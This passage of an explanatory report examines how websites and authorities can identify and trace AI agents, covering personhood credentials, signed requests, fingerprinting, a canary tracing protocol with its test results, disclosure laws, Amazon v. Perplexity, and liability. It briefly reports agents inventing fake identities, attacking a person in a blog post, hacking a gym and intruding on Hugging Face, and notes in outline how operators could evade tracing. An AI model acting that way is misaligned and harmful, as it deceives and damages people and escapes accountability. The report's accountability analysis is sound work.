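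The objection about anonymity is harder to answer. A credential reveals far less than the copy of a driving licence that a platform might otherwise demand, as supporters usually point out, but even a voluntary credential puts pressure on people who don't want one. On a hypothetical forum with 900 people and 100 AI accounts, where only the people can get a credential, AI accounts make up 25% of unverified accounts if 600 people verify themselves, and 67% if 850 do. In the second case, other members will reasonably distrust anyone without a credential. The 50 people still unverified have done nothing wrong, and some of them may have the best reasons to avoid any kind of registration.

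A strict limit also makes it harder for people to start over or keep a second identity. Someone banned by mistake can now open a new account, but under this scheme they could be shut out for good. A teenager who wants to ask about her sexuality under a different name from the one her classmates know would need a site that allows two accounts. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms. Allowing everyone two or three seems a reasonable compromise, since it would only slightly weaken the platform's protection against swarms.

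### Votes, public comments and surveys

Personhood credentials help most when an institution counts people. In an online community that votes on its rules, an operator with 1,000 agents would get only as many votes as it had credentials. Public consultations have a similar problem. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, according to sources cited by Adler and colleagues. A limit of one comment per credential would have made sending so many extremely expensive. The limit would not make the remaining comments representative, because people with credentials may differ from people without them.

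A survey company could use credentials to stop one person from joining its panel 50 times. The company would still not know whether each member answered the questions personally or had an AI answer them.

Volunteer projects would also benefit from requiring credentials. If the project targeted in AISI's live-internet runs had required them, the agent would have needed a different person's credential for each identity it invented. A sovereign agent would have to steal a credential or find someone willing to rent it one.

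Even with these credentials, the maintainer in the earlier example wouldn't know what rowan-k wants. If the account had a valid one, she would know only that a real person had once enrolled with an issuer. That person could be a fraudster, whose credential would look the same as anyone else's, or a well-meaning holder who had lost control of their agent, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done. She couldn't ask the issuer who the holder was, because the scheme prevents the issuer from knowing which of its members opened the account.

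## Identifying agents and tracing them to an account

Other methods try to identify the agent itself, or the customer account that pays for its model, instead of vouching for a person. Only some of them need the operator's cooperation.

### Signed requests

Any program can give a false name when it visits a website. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets the site check the name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The company that provides an agent creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address. Each time the agent requests a page, it uses the secret key to sign the site's name and an expiry time, and sends the signature with the address of the public key. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check that the matching secret key produced the signature.

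A scanner that calls itself ChatGPT would fail this check because it doesn't have OpenAI's secret key. But a valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a certain address, and, as Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. A fraudster can register a new web address for a few dollars, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If a site blocks that address, the fraudster can register another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents from one visit to the next.

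A signature from ChatGPT Agent identifies OpenAI, not the customer who set the task. The site can still send a complaint, with the exact time of the request, to OpenAI, which has the customer's account records. In the earlier example, a signature from rowan-k would go to the site that hosts the maintainer's project, so the site would have to check it and show her the result.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, so the proposal has influential backers. On 1 September 2026 it was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Companies can use it before it is final, and OpenAI was already signing ChatGPT Agent's requests in 2025. There seem to be no good public figures on how much agent traffic is signed. Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot protection, writes that few organisations have even measured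 how much of their traffic comes from agents that identify themselves as such. It advises sites to keep monitoring signed agents, since someone could steal a key.

### Agent IDs and registries

A site that has verified a signature may still know nothing about the agent except a web address. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that providers also publish a "Signature Agent Card", a file that gives the agent's identity, purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The provider writes the card itself, so the stated purpose is only a claim, but the site can compare it with what the agent does. If the card describes a price-comparison service and the agent starts guessing passwords, the site has good reason to block it.

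In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which each running instance of an AI system would have an ID that other people could use to look up facts about it, such as its record of past incidents. Two customers using the same product would have agents with different IDs. Chan and colleagues later discussed tying an agent to a person or company legally answerable for it. The maintainer could then find out who operates rowan-k, provided somebody had checked the operator's identity before issuing the ID.

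In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a project about identity and authorisation for AI agents, mainly for organisations that want to control their own. These organisations need to know which employee an agent is acting for, what it is allowed to access and what it has done. Good records of this kind would let a company quickly answer a complaint about one of its agents, but they wouldn't help when an agent's operator doesn't want to keep them.

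Not everyone wants agents to be traceable. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted agents and limit how many requests they make, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would protect the privacy of someone who uses an agent to read about an illness, but it would make it harder to find out who sent an agent that did damage.

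### Why only some operators sign

An honest operator signs its agent's requests because it wants sites to let the agent in. If the requests are unsigned, a site may mistake the agent for an attacker, or an attacker may pose as the agent and damage the operator's reputation. A criminal gains little from signing, since a stable identity would link their crimes.

Some honest operators also have reasons not to sign. A hobbyist may not know how, and a company may expect sites to use the signature to block its agent. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, declined to have Comet's agent identified in a way that would have let Amazon block it. If sites block every agent that identifies itself, only unidentified agents will get in.

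A site therefore has to offer signed agents something, such as more requests per hour. How much it learns from a missing signature depends on how many honest operators sign. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a forum in a day, and 50 of them are abusive and never sign. If 10% of the other 950 sign, about 6% of the unsigned agents are abusive, but if 90% sign, the share rises to about 34%. In the second case it makes sense to slow down unsigned agents or keep them away from the login page, though roughly two in three would still be innocent.

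The site first has to know which of its unsigned visitors are agents, because people's browsers don't sign requests either.

### Fingerprinting

A fingerprint here is a combination of technical traits and habits that distinguishes one kind of website visitor from another. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could recognise agents this way. They compared Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three open-source agents called AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. The open-source agents all ran on the same OpenAI model, so any differences among them came from the software around it.

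Each agent visited seven pages of a website built for the study 30 times and carried out small tasks, such as filling in a form or pressing a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three ordinary crawlers also visited the site. The researchers recorded the timing of each visitor's requests, the descriptive headers sent with them, how the visitor set up its encrypted connection, and how it used the mouse and keyboard. They trained a classifier on 29 of each visitor's 30 sessions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every session had been left out once.

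| Signals used | Accuracy over complete visits |
| --- | --- |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Mouse, keyboard and page activity | 100% |
| All four | 100% |

The first three results include the crawlers, which raise the averages because they were easy to recognise. The last two cover only people and the six agents. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical at the network level, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from its connection or headers alone. The three differed in how they moved the pointer and typed.

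A site would usually want to decide before a visit ends. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was just over 60%. That might justify a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

Kang and colleagues also removed the features most likely to reveal a visitor's computer, browser or network rather than the agent. Without this check, the classifier could have learned to recognise the researchers' laptop, which the human participants used. The F1 score fell from 0.744 to 0.711 for connections and from 0.790 to 0.741 for headers. The combined score stayed perfect because mouse and keyboard activity was enough by itself.

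The perfect score probably won't carry over to ordinary websites. Every visitor followed the same instructions on the same pages, and some of the differences came from the test itself. For example, four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. With only 30 human sessions, the true rate of wrongly flagging people could also be as high as about 10%. A classifier with that error rate would make no mistakes in 30 sessions about 4% of the time. The study didn't test newer versions of the agents, other browser families, or operators trying to avoid recognition.

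A site can use a fingerprint to tell that a visitor is running Browser Use. Despite the study's title, the fingerprint doesn't show whose agent it is, because anyone can download Browser Use. To find the operator, somebody has to connect the visit to an account.

### Tracing an agent with a canary

A vendor can't easily tell which of its many sessions a victim is complaining about, as the Hugging Face intrusion illustrated. Chocron and colleagues designed a canary protocol that gives the vendor something to search for.

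The protocol involves a victim, the agent and its operator, the vendor, and an authority that vendors trust to make requests, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. In the case of rowan-k, it could work like this:

1. The maintainer reports the account to the abuse team of the site that hosts her project.
2. The team posts a reply to rowan-k that mentions a test report numbered K7Q2ZD, a code it has just generated at random.
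3. Rowan-k answers within a minute. If it runs on a hosted model, it has probably sent the reply, including the code, to a vendor.
4. The team sends the code to each participating vendor and asks it to search the few minutes around the reply.
5. One vendor finds the code in a session and looks up the customer's account. It can warn or suspend the customer, or disclose who they are if the law requires it.

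The abuse team never sees the other sessions and doesn't need to know in advance which vendor to ask. The operator doesn't have to register or cooperate. But the agent has to read the canary, which is easy to arrange if it answers messages. If it chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave canaries there.

A random code is very unlikely to turn up by chance. With 36 possible symbols (26 letters and ten digits), the number of six-character codes is

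36⁶ = 2,176,782,336.

If a vendor searches ten million log entries that each contain one random code of this kind, the expected number of chance matches is

10,000,000 / 2,176,782,336 ≈ 0.005.

Real entries can contain more random codes, because an agent may read long pages full of order numbers and file names. With 100 random codes in each entry, the figure would rise to about 0.46. Using eight characters instead of six would reduce it to about 0.0004.

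A more likely mistake is to match the code to the session of an innocent person who had read it. The maintainer might paste the whole conversation into a chatbot to ask about it, and the vendor would then find K7Q2ZD under her account. A longer code wouldn't prevent this. The abuse team would have to look at what each matching session was doing, or send the code where only rowan-k would see it.

### How well canaries worked in tests

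Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol with messaging agents, agents that collect web pages, and an agent that solves hacking challenges. When the operator did not filter what the agent read, the search found every exact code they had planted in conversations and in the hacking challenges. Codes on web pages were harder to get to the model, because many agents shorten or reformat a page first. Even when another language model did the shortening, each of the best-placed codes got through more than 60% of the time.

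An operator who expects to be traced could remove such codes. For these cases, the researchers used canaries based on meaning, such as the mood of a caller or the layout of a page. No single canary is distinctive, so the authority picks several at random from a long list and keeps its choice secret. The vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them. In the results below, the researchers planted five canaries each time.

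| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Other sessions matched by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |

These mistakes matter much more than chance matches between random codes. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the time window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. The error rate for web pages would produce more than 1,000. Requiring all five canaries on web pages cuts the false match rate to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages.

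The authority could repeat the test with a new set of canaries. If the errors were independent, only about two of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match both times, and a third round would probably eliminate them. The real one would have about a 90% chance of matching all three times. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a long, varied conversation may contain many of the listed traits and match repeatedly. The researchers sensibly intend the search to produce a shortlist for people to review.

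The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. A language model wrote all the conversations. On web pages and in the hacking challenges, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The error rate for hacking challenges also comes from only 150 sessions.

Operators who knew about the method could partly evade it, more easily in conversations than on web pages. Doing so generally made their agents less effective, though the researchers measured evasion and effectiveness partly in separate runs. A criminal might accept a less effective agent to stay hidden.

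### What tracing requires

The protocol doesn't cover self-hosted models, and some operators would probably switch to them if canaries became common. Even then, those operators would lose the advantages of using a vendor, which would be a modest success.

Tracing an agent also requires the vendor's cooperation. A vendor in another country may ignore a request from an American platform, and one that has promised customers not to store their data may have nothing to search. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest, but in the best-documented cases of 2026 the agents belonged to companies that develop and host models themselves. OpenAI, for example, would have had to investigate itself if it had received a search request about the agents on the German-language wiki. The request would still have been worth sending, because OpenAI's staff would have found it harder to overlook than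 the warning signs they missed.

Privacy is a serious problem because the same search can identify someone who has done nothing wrong. A government could put a code in a banned pamphlet and ask vendors which customers had pasted the pamphlet into a chatbot. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, limit the number of requests each party can make, and keep a record for auditors. How well these safeguards protect people depends on who authorises the parties. Searches based on meaning are more intrusive than searches for a code, because the vendor has to analyse every session in the time window and then look more closely at any that match by mistake.

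A reasonable compromise would be for vendors to search for exact codes when an established platform reports abuse, but to require a court order before naming a customer or searching by meaning. Often nobody needs the customer's name. For example, the maintainer only wants rowan-k to stop, and the vendor can arrange that by contacting its customer.

### Laws that require disclosure

Tracing would matter less if the law required agents to identify themselves. By December 2026 several laws called for some disclosure, but they mostly required businesses to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, not to reveal who was operating it.

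The European Union has the broadest rule. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, but the transparency rules already apply, as The Week notes. The Omnibus also gave providers of existing systems a few more months to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

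Article 50 also covers free, open-source agent programs, but their operators can often change them. If a hobbyist deletes the developer's "I am an AI" notice, recipients won't see it, and the Act places few duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An agent that only clicks through an online shop may never interact with a person, and if it doesn't, Article 50 doesn't require disclosure to the shop.

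The United States has no general federal rule requiring AI agents to disclose what they are, and state laws focus on commerce. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to say so if a consumer clearly asks. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer might mistake for a person. Rowan-k is not selling anything or discussing an election, so these laws probably wouldn't require it to disclose anything to the maintainer.

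China's rules come closer to identifying a responsible company. Since September 2025, they have required online services to label AI-generated content visibly and to put the service provider's name or code in the file's metadata. The metadata would help an investigator who has the original file identify the provider, but it does not identify the person who gave the order, and it is of little use if someone copies the text into a message.

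At the end of 2025, most agent products had no documented default of disclosing that they were AI. It is too early to tell how much Article 50 will change this.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known court case about undisclosed agents was brought by a website that wanted to recognise them. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to be transparent about the assistant (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to block Comet because AI agents don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

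Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the judge thought Amazon's refusal to allow the assistant mattered even if customers had given it permission to use their accounts. An appeals court put the order on hold eight days later.

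On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes how much the decision depended on the way Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. It treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

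Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary order and Amazon's chances of winning, so it didn't end the lawsuit.

The court also said that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. The result might be different for an agent that contacts a website directly from a company's servers. Websites can still ban agents in their terms of service and sue for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray gives the example of LinkedIn, which lost an appeal over the same anti-hacking law against a company that copied its public pages. LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

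For now, a company whose agent works through its user's browser probably doesn't break federal anti-hacking law just by failing to identify the agent to a website. This is good for people who want to choose their own tools, and the court worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals. But it leaves websites to rely on detection and on contracts, which they can't enforce against operators they can't find.

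### Liability when nobody can find the operator

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, everyone knew which company had built the agent, and Amazon knew whose customer account it was using. ZwillGen reports that the court still found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. Courts have even less guidance when the operator is unknown.

A victim in the United States can often start by suing an unnamed "John Doe" and asking the court to order companies to hand over account records. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people for using stolen access to its AI services to make harmful images, and within about two months it had identified four of them. The case involved an image generator rather than an autonomous agent, but the same approach would work for an agent with a vendor account. It would be expensive for a volunteer like the maintainer, and it would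 fail if the operator had stolen the access keys to someone else's account.

Even if the operator is found, they may not have broken the anti-hacking law, which requires intent. The man whose agent reportedly hacked a gym to get him into a Pilates class may not have intended any hacking. On the appeals court's reasoning, the agent is a tool and can't break that law itself. A victim might still win a civil claim by showing that the operator was careless, for instance in ignoring warnings or leaving the agent running after it had caused trouble.

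The victim could also sue the developer or the company that sold the agent. A new EU product liability directive makes this easier for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them or destroys their property or personal data, without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post. It also exempts free software developed or supplied outside a business.

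Holding developers liable for every agent built on their models would give victims somebody to sue and developers more reason to prevent abuse. But it would also make developers pay for crimes they may have had no practical way to prevent, especially if someone had retrained a model whose weights they had released. A fairer rule would tie a company's liability to what it could control. A vendor would be liable if it kept serving an agent after receiving a well-documented complaint, but not if it stopped the agent promptly. The rule would also encourage vendors to respond to canary searches.

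Authorities can act before such rules exist. The Week reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Alabama's attorney general used existing consumer-protection law to demand information from OpenAI. This was possible because OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own.

If nobody can trace the agent to anyone, the victim usually bears the loss. Other areas of law address this problem with compensation schemes. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers. The EU's new directive allows governments to set up schemes for victims of defective products who have nobody to claim from. A levy on AI vendors could pay for a fund for victims of untraceable agents, but customers of hosted models would then be paying for damage done by people who run their own models. The fund would also have to decide whether an agent had caused the damage,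 often with no more evidence than the victim had.
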